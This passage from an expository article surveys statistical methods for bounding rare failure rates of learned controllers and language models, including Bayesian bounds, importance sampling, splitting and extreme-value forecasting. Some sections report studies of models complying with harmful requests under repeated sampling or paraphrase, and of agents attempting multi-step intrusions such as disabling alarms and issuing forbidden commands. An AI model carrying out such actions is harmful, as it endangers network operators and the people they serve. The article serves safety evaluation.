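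Zhao and colleagues extended the theorem in 2020 to cover new versions of a system, which matters for a controller that the vendor keeps retraining. Suppose the old version has just completed the 69 million clean miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the old miles count in full. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. With the same beliefs, the controller would need about three weeks of clean operation after retraining at 99%, and more than six months at 80%. If the vendor retrains it monthly, only the three-week requirement can be met before the next retraining.

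### When the safety claim may be wrong

Before a new aircraft or reactor enters service, engineers usually argue from its design and the checks on it that its failure probability is below some very small figure. Such arguments occasionally prove badly wrong, as they did for the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, propose including that possibility in the estimate. Let *q*L be the claimed limit on the failure probability, *p*L the probability that the claim is true, and *q*H the highest failure probability that is credible if it is false. The probability that the next use fails is then at most

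*p*L × *q*L + (1 − *p*L) × *q*H

In their example, engineers claim a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ and are 99% confident in the claim. If it is wrong, they are sure that the figure is no worse than 10⁻³. The bound is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

This bound is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the engineers claimed 10⁻¹² with the same 99% confidence, the bound would still be 10⁻⁵. Raising their confidence to 99.9% would lower it to 10⁻⁶.

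Suppose the controller's vendor claims at most one regional failure in 100 million changes. The operator is 95% confident in the claim, and sure that the true figure is no worse than one in 10,000. The upper bound on the probability that a change causes a regional failure is then one in 200,000, or 500 times the vendor's figure. Bishop and colleagues recommend adding a fallback claim. If the operator were also 90% confident that, if the vendor's claim is wrong, the failure probability is still below one in a million, the bound would improve to about one in 1.8 million. A company or regulator could find realistic values for these confidences by studying how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much.

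Clean operation lowers the bound in two ways. It makes the claim more likely to be true, and it makes the worst alternatives unbelievable, so the assessor has to replace *q*H with a lower figure. After *n* clean uses, the most damaging alternative that is still plausible is a failure probability of about 1/*n*. Anything much higher would probably have caused a failure already, and anything much lower adds little risk. When the claim is more likely true than not, the bound is then roughly

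*q*L + [(1 − *p*L)/*p*L] × 1/(2.7*n*)

Bishop and colleagues give an example that starts with 80% confidence that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the bound falls to one in 10,000. By the formula above, it takes about 9,000 such uses in total to reach one in 50,000, and the bound approaches one in 100,000 but never reaches it.

An aircraft takes a long time to make 1,000 flights, but the controller makes 1,000 changes in two and a half hours. After one month without failures, the operator that was 95% confident in the vendor's claim, with no fallback claim, would have a bound of about one in 14 million. An operator that began with 50% confidence would have a bound of about one in 1.1 million. This more than tenfold difference comes from their priors, since both had the same month of evidence.

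The rule of three supports a bound of only one in 100,000 from the same month. The two results differ partly because the two-part bound uses a prior and the rule of three does not, and partly because they measure different things. The two-part bound limits the average failure probability over everything the assessor considers possible, which is the figure needed to calculate average yearly harm. The rule of three gives a level that the true probability is unlikely to exceed. Zhao and colleagues warn against mixing such measures because the worst-case prior for one can be too optimistic for another.

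### When failures come in clusters

These calculations treat changes as independent, but there is good reason to doubt that in a network. Changes made on the same day share the same weather and software version. If all of a day's changes succeeded or failed together, a month without failures would amount to 30 observations instead of 300,000, and the 95% upper bound would be about one bad day in ten.

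Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied the problem with a model that has two unknowns. One is the ordinary failure probability, *x*. The other, λ, is the probability that a failure on one use leads straight to a failure on the next. If λ equals *x*, the outcomes are independent, and if λ is higher, failures and successes come in clusters. The probability of *n* clean uses is

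(1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

In the extreme case where λ is 1, the first outcome repeats forever and the formula reduces to 1 − *x* for any *n*. A system with a failure probability of one in 10,000 would then have a 99.99% chance of a clean record of any length, and the assessor would learn nothing from clean uses after the first.

An assessor who thinks such clustering is even possible can therefore lose confidence as clean uses accumulate. Suppose the assessor is 75% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000, assigns a 5% probability to clustering, and wants to show that the failure probability is below one in 10,000. In the worst case, confidence in that bound rises from 75% to about 90% after 37,000 clean uses, then falls to 85% after 100,000 and to 9% after 500,000.

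Even a very good system should fail eventually. If a system fails on average once in 100,000 uses, with failures independent of one another, it has less than a 1% chance of completing 500,000 uses without a failure. A run that long therefore begins to suggest that failures are not independent, and perfectly clustered failures would easily explain it. Salako and Zhao proved that worst-case confidence tends to zero as the run lengthens, for any continuous prior that allows some positive correlation.

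They also describe how such a run could occur in practice, either because the test cases were unusually easy or because the check for failures missed them. A network operator could have both problems if the weather was calm for a month and the alarm system did not register dropped calls. When confidence falls, the operator should investigate the record before adding to it, for example by checking whether the alarms respond to a deliberately harmful change on test equipment. The falling confidence does not mean that the controller has become more dangerous.

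A second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), found that very small doubts about whether test outcomes are independent can matter. After 100,000 tests without a failure, an assessor certain of independence could claim a 99% bound of about one in 21,000 on the probability of failure. For an assessor who saw a 0.35% chance that outcomes cluster, the bound was one in ten. Suspecting instead that failures and successes tend to alternate made almost no difference when there were no failures.

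Confidence does not fall sharply if the software might contain no faults, since a faultless program can run without failure for any length of time. An assessor who assigns a 70% probability to faultlessness and 5% to clustering ends up at least 93% confident in the bound. This may be a fair belief about a short fixed rule or a simple reactor shutdown system, but Salako and Zhao consider it unrealistic for a self-driving car's machine-learning software, and it would be hard to defend for the controller.

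A few failures can also help the assessor. A failure followed by a long run of successes proves that outcomes do not simply repeat and that the monitoring can detect at least one kind of failure. Confidence can then approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the amount of failure-free operation the assessor needs.

### Records that contain failures

Until recently, researchers solved conservative Bayesian problems mostly one at a time, each with its own proof. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution to one common problem, which is to find the lowest justifiable probability that the next *m* uses will all succeed, given the numbers of past successes and failures. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into any number of ranges and states a belief about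 each. As the ranges become finer, the answer approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference with a complete prior.

The conservative method was compared with a uniform prior for an assessor who wants 99% confidence that the next 46 uses will succeed. The conservative assessor's beliefs match the uniform prior but are specified only for three ranges of failure probability, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000.

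| Failures so far | Total uses needed, uniform prior | Total uses needed, conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

The conservative method needs ten times as many uses when there have been no failures, and about five times as many after several. If the assessor's starting beliefs distinguish only two ranges, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability to zero, and no number of later successes can raise it. Anyone assessing a learned controller should expect some failures, and therefore has to start with more detailed beliefs.

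Salako and Muhammad also discuss what to do with the record after a fault is repaired. Many engineers would discard it and start counting again from zero. Littlewood and Wright had already shown that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. If the invented operator restarted its count after every blackout, it would eventually get a long clean run by luck.

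### Changes in operating conditions

In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) criticizes these calculations as "black-box" methods because they count every mile alike, regardless of the conditions in which a car drove. His alternative estimates a separate accident rate for each type of condition and how often each type occurs, and updates both estimates as the cars drive.

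In an admittedly contrived example, five cars each drive 100 miles without an accident. The assessor had expected the most dangerous of five types of road condition to make up 10% of driving, but it made up about 25% of these miles, so the assessor raises its expected share to 23%. The estimated accident rate falls slightly in every condition, but the overall average rises from about 2.3 to 2.5 accidents per 1,000 miles because the assessor now expects more driving in the worst conditions. If the mix of road conditions had been known and fixed, the same accident-free miles would have lowered the average to about 2.0.

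Before the test, the assessor was 2.8% confident that the cars have at most one accident per 1,000 miles. After it, that confidence was 2.3% by Popov's method, 2.8% under conservative Bayesian inference, and 5.4% under ordinary black-box inference. Popov concludes that the conservative method is not always conservative. For a looser target of two accidents per 1,000 miles, he reports a wider gap, 54% under the conservative method and 36% under his own. The 54% appears too high, because the calculation uses a 41% confidence in a rate of at most two per 1,000 as if it were confidence in a rate of at most one. Without that substitution, the conservative figure would stay at 41%, still above 36%.

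Popov also finds the conservative method too severe once accidents happen. Two accidents in the 500 miles reduced confidence in the stricter target to about one in a million under that method, compared with 2.2% under his own.

The developers had acknowledged part of the problem in 2019, when Zhao and colleagues limited their method to testing that statistically matches expected use and listed testing in varied conditions as future work. Salako and Muhammad, who do not respond to Popov, call the method's conservatism "relative, not absolute", since it depends on the model and the claim as well as on the beliefs. Popov accepts that the average mix of conditions may be stable for a large fleet. His method assumes that accident rates in different conditions are unrelated, so a good record on motorways provides no information about city streets. He notes that black-box methods assume the opposite,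 that every mile is equally informative about all conditions, and the truth probably lies between the two.

His criticism applies to networks whenever the operational profile changes, and operators can act on it because they can log the conditions of every change. If 1% of the controller's 300,000 changes happened during storms, a clean month includes only 3,000 storm changes, and the rule of three gives a bound of one in 1,000 for storms. If storms later account for 10% of changes, storm failures alone could affect one change in 10,000, ten times the bound calculated from the whole month. To support a bound of one in 100,000 for storms, the operator would need 300,000 clean storm changes, which would take more than eight years at 100 a day.

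## Measuring small failure rates in tests before deployment

The hypothetical operator would need more than eight years to observe 300,000 storm changes on its live network, but its engineers could simulate that many before deploying the controller. However, the mix of cases in a test suite rarely matches the mix in use, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear even in millions of tests.

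### From test results to a failure rate

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines a learned model's failure probability as the share of wrong responses in an endless series of inputs, where each input turns up as often as it does in use. Testers can estimate it by sorting inputs into classes. They measure the failure rate *p* in each class and weight it by *w*, the class's share of the operational profile:

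*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

Suppose the operator has a simulator that shows whether a change would black out a town. Its engineers test 40 million changes in ordinary weather, of which 20 fail, and 2 million in storms, of which 100 fail. These failure rates, one in 2 million and one in 20,000, match those in the earlier storm example. If 1% of changes happen during storms, the weighted rate is again about one in a million. If the operator expects a stormier winter, it can reuse these results with new weights.

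The 95% upper bound on the one-in-a-million estimate is about 1.2 in a million. Most of the uncertainty comes from ordinary weather, where the failure rate has 99% of the weight but is based on only 20 failures. One extra storm test would still reduce the uncertainty about four times as much as one extra ordinary-weather test, because changes fail far more often in storms and the engineers have run far fewer tests in them.

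*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses a standard formula for the number of random tests needed. An observed failure rate *p* from *n* tests has a margin of error of about 1.96 × √(*p*/*n*) at 95% confidence. If the permitted limit is one failure in a million and the true rate is half that, showing that the rate is below the limit takes about 7.7 million tests. The rule of three requires only 3 million tests, but the system must pass all of them.

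Searching for bugs does not measure how often a program fails. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that finding a failure proves that the program can fail, but not that its failure rate exceeds a given limit. Three failures in 1,000 random tests give an estimated rate of 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06% to 0.9%, so the true rate could still be under a limit of 0.1%. With 300 failures in 100,000 random tests, the true rate is almost certainly above that limit. Ordinary confidence intervals are not valid if the tester stops as soon as the results look good, but the paper also offers intervals that stay valid no matter when the tester stops.

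### When the profile is only roughly known

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies profile weighting to language models. Its method, HIP-LLM, shares information between related classes, so results on one kind of programming task influence the estimate for another kind that has few tests. It also replaces the single prior with a range of priors and calculates a result for each.

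For example, suppose a coin lands heads in three of ten flips, and the assessor can justify any prior equivalent to adding one to three heads and one to three tails. The estimated chance of heads then ranges from 4/14 to 6/14, or about 29% to 43%. With 1,000 flips, the same priors would hardly change the estimate.

The team tested four models on programming problems and reading questions. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well on yes-or-no questions about short passages, but GPT-4o did much worse on high-school multiple-choice questions. The table shows the weighted failure rate for three mixes of these two kinds of question, calculated from the published accuracies.

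| Share of multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 11% |
| 52% | 28% | 13% |
| 90% | 41% | 15% |

Someone who did not know the mix of classes could still give a useful figure for Sonnet 4.5, but not for GPT-4o. An error in the profile matters only to the extent that failure rates differ between classes. The controller's failure rates differ a hundredfold between storms and ordinary weather, so the operator needs a good estimate of how common storms will be. The paper's overall comparison gives GPT-4o a success rate of at least 80%, close behind Sonnet 4.5, but the paper's accuracy figures give GPT-4o about 68% with the same weights.

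The researchers took their profile from the sizes of the test sets, which they acknowledge would not be adequate for a real deployment. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to groups of agents and showed how to get a profile from a usage log. If *m* of *M* logged requests belong to a class, the expected share of requests in that class lies between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*), where *s* is the weight given to prior opinion. With *s* set at 2, one request about emergency calls in a log of 100 gives a share between 1% and 2.9%. For 100 such requests in a log of 10,000, the range is 1.00% to 1.02%.

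This formula treats log entries as independent. The hypothetical operator's first-month log contains 3,000 storm changes, but they might all come from one storm, in which case the operator could learn little from them about how many storms to expect next year.

Tunctürk and colleagues tried the approach on a program in which three language models read a web page about a chemical, list its official hazard statements and settle differences by majority vote. They assumed that 20% of requests would concern chemicals with a single hazard statement, and estimated a failure probability between 3.6% and 6.2%. When they let that share vary from 5% to 35%, the width of the range grew from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Uncertainty about the models contributed more to this width than uncertainty about usage did.

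The best model, GPT-5-mini, made no errors in 90 runs, and the method put its failure probability between 0.05% and 3.6%. That range was probably too narrow, because the runs covered only nine chemicals, each tested ten times. When the researchers counted chemicals instead of runs, the range became 0.4% to 33.5%. A simulator that generates 2 million storm cases from recordings of five storms would have the same weakness.

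### Importance sampling

If a failure has a probability of one in 100,000, most of the tests in a random sample are wasted on cases that succeed. Importance sampling makes failures appear more often and then corrects for it:

1. Choose a new mix of test cases that contains more of those likely to fail.
2. Draw test cases from this mix and record the failures.
3. Give each failure a weight, which is the probability of drawing that case in real use divided by the probability of drawing it in the test.
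4. Add up the weights and divide by the number of tests.

For example, suppose the controller fails only when a cell is running on its backup battery in a storm. One change in 1,000 is made in this situation, and the controller gets 1% of those wrong, so its true failure probability is one in 100,000. The engineers run 10,000 tests and draw half of them from this situation.

| Situation | Share in use | Share of tests | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
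|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, on battery | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Everything else | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing 0.1 by 10,000 gives the correct failure rate, one in 100,000, with a standard error of about 14%. Plain random sampling would need about 5 million tests to produce the 50 failures required for the same precision.

The method works this well only if the engineers know where the failures are. Suppose the controller also fails once in 100,000 times in all other situations, which doubles its true failure probability. The 5,000 tests of those situations have only a 5% chance of containing such a failure. The other 95% of the time, the engineers would report about half the true failure probability, with a standard error too small to reflect the mistake.

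### The "five-nines" study

A system with "five nines" reliability succeeds at least 99.999% of the time, so it fails at most once in 100,000 uses on average. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to measure rare failures in three small language models. They varied the names and numbers in nine school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. The models answered each version several times, and the majority answer was taken as the final one.

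The failures were concentrated in certain versions of the problems. In a problem about a juggler, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In a problem about a recipe for sweet drinks, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors occurred when the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1, because the model often converted cups to teaspoons unnecessarily.

The researchers found these patterns with the cross-entropy method, which begins with every value equally likely, tests a batch of cases, and moves probability towards the values that appear in the failures. After ten rounds, failure-prone cases dominated the sample. The researchers also drew at least a tenth of the final sample from the original mix. This gives some protection against missing failures outside these patterns, and it limits the weight of any single failure to ten.

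The table shows the results for one problem, about fish attached to a larger fish, with 16 answers per vote. The ranges are 99% confidence intervals.

| Model | Failures per 100,000 | Reduction in tests compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 25 ± 2 | 3.8-fold |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33 ± 2 | 5.3-fold |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 61 ± 2 | 16-fold |

An ordinary benchmark would have scored all three above 99.9% and shown no clear difference. Most savings across the problems were more than twofold, and the largest was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit. There was almost no saving for the same model on a popcorn problem, where it failed 2.6% of the time in many different ways.

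The lowest failure rate the study measured was about 17 in 100,000, which is higher than its title suggests. It reached five nines (99.999% reliability) only for combinations of model and problem in which no failure occurred, where it gives an upper bound of 5.3 failures in a million. This is the usual bound for a million trials without a failure, using a 99% interval. Importance sampling did not improve the bound, because the search has no pattern to follow until something fails. The million trials also reused 16 to 40 stored answers to each version of a problem, so they contain less information than a million fresh answers would.

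The approach should suit a radio controller fairly well, because the controller's inputs are already a list of values such as load, signal strength and battery level. However, Kim and colleagues treated every version of a problem as equally likely, and an operator would have to substitute its own profile of how likely each version is.

A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so an agent that handles a trouble report correctly once may mishandle it the next time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times.

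To estimate these probabilities with fewer answers, the team altered each model's internal calculations to make it less likely to refuse. They then sampled the altered model's answers and weighted each by how likely the original model was to produce it. This method needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers as plain sampling to match its results, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

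Innocuous rewording had a very large effect. For one request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would comply rose from about one in a million to 19% after a paraphrase. The lower figure is uncertain because the team checked its method against 10,000 plain samples, too few to confirm a probability that low. Even so, an operator that tests an agent on only one wording of each trouble report could badly misjudge its failure rate. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which vendors of commercial agents often withhold, and uses another model to judge which answers are harmful.

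### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling needs some failures to learn from. Multilevel splitting can begin without any, as long as testers can measure how close a run came to failing. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a regional blackout means losing thousands of cells, its probability is

P(10 cells lost) × P(100 lost, given 10) × P(1,000 lost, given 100) × P(region lost, given 1,000)

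If each of the four factors is one in 100, the probability of losing the whole region is one in 100 million. Engineers simulate 10,000 runs and keep the 100 or so that lose at least 10 cells. They copy these until they have 10,000 again, vary each copy at random, and count how many lose at least 100 cells. They repeat this until they reach the whole region. Ideally, the four rounds, 40,000 runs in total, would give an estimate with a standard error of about 20%. Plain sampling would need 2.5 billion runs for the same precision. The real saving is smaller because copies of the same run resemble each other.

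Defining levels by the number of lost cells works for a failure that spreads from cell to cell. It works badly for a single faulty command that shuts down a region at once, because a run that has lost 10 cells is no more likely than any other to include that command.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared splitting with three other methods for estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The rare event was a language model, given random text, choosing one particular word or word fragment as the most likely to come next. The reference values came from running the models on about 4.3 billion random inputs.

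Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that trigger the event. For the rarest events, they often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method, quadratic logit decomposition, takes the numbers that the model computes just before its output for each input, divides them into two parts, and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. It avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to the same internal numbers. Its estimates centred more closely on the true values but were more scattered, and some were much too low.

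Splitting beat quadratic logit decomposition in most comparisons when the researchers weighted overestimates and underestimates about equally, but quadratic logit decomposition did better when they gave underestimates more weight. One common score, the Itakura–Saito loss, penalizes an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as much as one ten times too high, so methods that usually overestimate do well under it.

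An operator deciding whether to let a controller act without approval would probably rather overestimate its failure rate, and perhaps run some unnecessary checks, than underestimate it and have a regional blackout. The most dangerous result is an estimate of zero from a search that missed existing failures, because it looks like proof of safety. An operator comparing many harmless faults to decide which to fix first might prefer the less biased method.

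The experiments used transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, but very small ones with one to four layers. Nobody has shown that the same ranking holds for large models or for realistic text. The reference values are uncertain at the low end, because a probability of one in a billion corresponds to about four occurrences in the whole sample. Splitting may also explore internal numbers that no possible input would produce. For these reasons, Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a guarantee.

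### Tasks with several steps

In HIP-LLM, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that every task starts afresh, and they exclude agents that carry memory between tasks. Some of the worst things an agent could do on a network take several steps, such as finding a password, logging in to a controller, disabling an alarm and issuing a forbidden command. Agents rarely complete the whole sequence, so testers often start the agent at each step in turn and check whether it can complete that one step.

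Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculated how high the chance of success could still be when every attempt in such a test fails. They used a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. If the chance of success were 8.8% at every step, a model would still fail all forty attempts 2.5% of the time. The results therefore cannot rule out an 8.8% chance per step at 97.5% confidence.

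The risk depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of 0.088⁴, or about one in 17,000. In *B* attempts, each at a single step, such a run can start at any of the first *B* − 3, so the risk that the agent completes the task is at most (*B* − 3) × 0.088⁴. The risk therefore stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted proof extends this limit to 185.

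If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough. The risk is then about 0.8% after ten attempts and 1.2% after eleven, so the same forty failures show that the risk is at most 1% only for up to ten attempts. The difference grows with the number of attempts. To show that the risk stays below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 failed attempts if failures erase progress, and about 16 million if they do not.

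An operator can influence which limit applies, for example by ending the agent's session and deleting its notes after a failed step. But that does not undo what the agent has already done outside its session and notes. A disabled alarm stays off until someone turns it back on, and a stolen password works until someone changes it.

Both limits assume that the chance of success at each step in use is never higher than in the tests, whatever the agent has done before. This assumption, which the tests cannot check, would be false if the agent learned from its failures or if the prepared starting points were harder than the situations it reached by itself. The calculation also assumes that the agent cannot skip a step or find another route.

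A shared cause can also make the assumption false. Suppose 1% of networks still use the manufacturer's default passwords, and an agent succeeds at every step on those networks and at none elsewhere. Tests on randomly chosen networks would show a 1% chance of success at each step. For a two-step task in which the agent keeps its progress, the calculation would give a one in 10,000 chance of finishing in two attempts, but the true chance is one in 100. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues, which found that estimates built from separate steps can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

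## Forecasting failures that tests have not yet produced

Tests that replay real use can forecast common failures fairly well. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with one version of OpenAI's model, had a newer version write the next reply, and used its rate of bad replies as a forecast. Most forecasts came within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. But a million replayed conversations have only about a one in ten chance of containing a failure that happens once in 10 million. The hypothetical operator's tests are likewise unlikely to include its regional blackout, which happens once in 100 million changes.

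Importance sampling and multilevel splitting address the shortage of failures by producing more of them. Another approach is to measure how close each test came to failing and extrapolate using extreme value theory, the statistics of the highest and lowest values in a sample.

### Scoring inputs that have not failed

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed such a forecast at Anthropic. Because a language model's answers vary, each input has its own probability of producing a failure. Someone who asks 1,000 questions once each may see 1,000 harmless answers, although one question had a 1% chance of a harmful answer and another a one in a billion chance. The method uses those differences:

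1. Draw test inputs at random from the kind the system will receive in use.
2. Estimate each input's failure probability *p*, either by running it many times or from the probabilities the model computes for each word.
3. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms.
4. Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity. The highest of 1,000 scores counts as about one in 1,000, and the second highest as about one in 500.
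5. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of inputs expected in use.

Suppose engineers test an agent on 1,000 trouble reports, estimate the probability that it issues a forbidden command for each report, and convert that probability to a score. One report in 100 scores −2 or more, and one in 1,000 scores −1.5 or more, so the threshold rises by 0.5 each time the rarity increases tenfold.

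| Rarity of the report | Score ψ | Probability of a forbidden command | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 0 | 37% | Forecast |

The unusual scale keeps every forecast between 0 and 100%. The probability rises about 18-fold from the first row to the second, and two more rises of that size would take it to 379%, which is impossible.

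The forecast gives the agent a 19% chance of issuing a forbidden command each time it handles the worst of 100,000 reports. To forecast total failures, the engineers add up the probabilities for all the reports. If this line holds, handling 100,000 reports once each would lead to about six forbidden commands, only about one of them from the ten worst reports. Running each of the 1,000 test reports once would have had about a 6% chance of producing any forbidden commands.

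### Why extreme value theory suggests a line

The average of many independent values tends towards a normal distribution, whatever distribution the values come from. *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* (2024) describes the equivalent result for extremes. Under certain conditions, the maximum of many independent values from one distribution tends towards a Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull distribution. Leonard Tippett, who pioneered the theory, worked for the British cotton industry and noticed that the strength of a thread depended on its weakest fibres.

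For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and spread β, the probability that a score exceeds ψ is

*S*(ψ) = 1 − exp(−e^(−(ψ − μ)/β))

At high scores the inner exponential is very small, and since 1 − e^(−ε) is almost equal to ε when ε is small,

log *S*(ψ) ≈ −ψ/β + μ/β

This is a straight line, so scores become rarer by the same factor with each equal increase. The other two forms curve. Under a Fréchet distribution the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, and under a Weibull distribution they level off below an upper limit.

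The theorem does not determine which form a language model's scores will follow. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy with training. The logarithm of a model's average error, measured as the average of −log *p* for the correct text, tends to fall in a straight line against the logarithm of the effort put into training. Searching *n* inputs for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so log(−log *p*) for the worst input might likewise fall in a straight line against log *n*. The analogy is a reason to try a line, but it doesn't prove that the scores follow one.

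### Forecasts for up to 90,000 queries

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model generate 100,000 questions on each of 19 topics, all requests for information about dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They put the questions to four Claude models. In most experiments, *p* was the probability that a model would reply with one particular harmful sentence. They could compute this probability without generating any answers. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

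They compared the line with a log-normal fit, a bell curve fitted to all the scores and therefore determined mainly by ordinary questions. In the table, an error of one order of magnitude means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Measure | Straight line | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
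| Average error for the share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error for the chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line's worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. These results are good for such a long extrapolation, but the misses were large. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even forecasts that missed by a large factor were usually off by less than two percentage points.

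In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 questions and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. Part of the improvement probably comes from the narrower range, since 500 answers cannot measure a probability far below one in 500. Inputs with no sampled failures also have an estimated *p* of zero, which has no usable score. Better estimates from importance sampling or splitting could help, as Parulekar and Liu suggest for their own method.

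Angell and colleagues made a related forecast from sampled probabilities. They estimated the risk of each request in a random 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests, and accurately predicted how likely the other 70% were to include a request above a given risk. This was an easier task, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and both groups probably contained rewordings of the same requests.

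Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, describes using a few thousand queries to calculate the worst case among millions. The worst-query experiments stopped at 90,000 queries, and Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue at larger scales but did not test this. Their test and deployment queries always came from the same source, so an operator would also have to consider distribution shift in its live network.

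In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the regular pattern may reflect differences in how harmful a dataset's prompts are, more than variation in a model's answers. If so, a line fitted to one set of inputs may be useless for another. An operator could still use a line fitted to its own test inputs if they matched its operational profile, but it could not use one fitted to a vendor's benchmark.

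### Forecasts that were too low on real prompts

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the forecast on 85,601 toxic prompts written by real people, taken from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, the largest more than a hundred times the size of the smallest, and repeated each forecast 200 times with different random samples.

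With 44 test prompts, the median forecast for each of the eleven models was too low at some of the deployment sizes tried. At the size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

These figures describe each model's worst case, and 44 prompts is less than half the smallest test set that Jones and colleagues used. They show that the method can badly underestimate risk on ordinary data that no one designed to defeat it, but not that it usually underestimates risk.

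More test prompts may not make the forecast more accurate. For one small model, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast a similar score for deployments ten times the size of the test set. On average, the forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000, and much too high with 25,000. An operator that checked the method with one number of test prompts could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about its accuracy with another.

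### Noise, curvature and missing inputs

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error into three main parts:

forecast − true highest score ≈ noise + curvature − effect of missing inputs

**Noise** comes from chance differences in which inputs appear in the test and in later use. Apart from a scaling factor, its distribution is the same for every model. With ten scores, it makes forecasts too high on average. The method plots the highest of 1,000 scores as a one in 1,001 event, but on a logarithmic scale that score is on average rarer, so the fitted line rises too steeply. This bias may explain why about two-thirds of the worst-query forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too high. Analysts can remove the bias by plotting the scores at slightly different positions, but the random scatter remains.

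**Curvature** is the error from fitting a straight line to a tail that bends. The forecast is too high if the true scores rise more slowly than the line, and too low if they rise faster. The shape of the tail depends on the model, so experience with one vendor's agent is of little use in predicting this error for another's. Fitting a more flexible curve can reduce the error.

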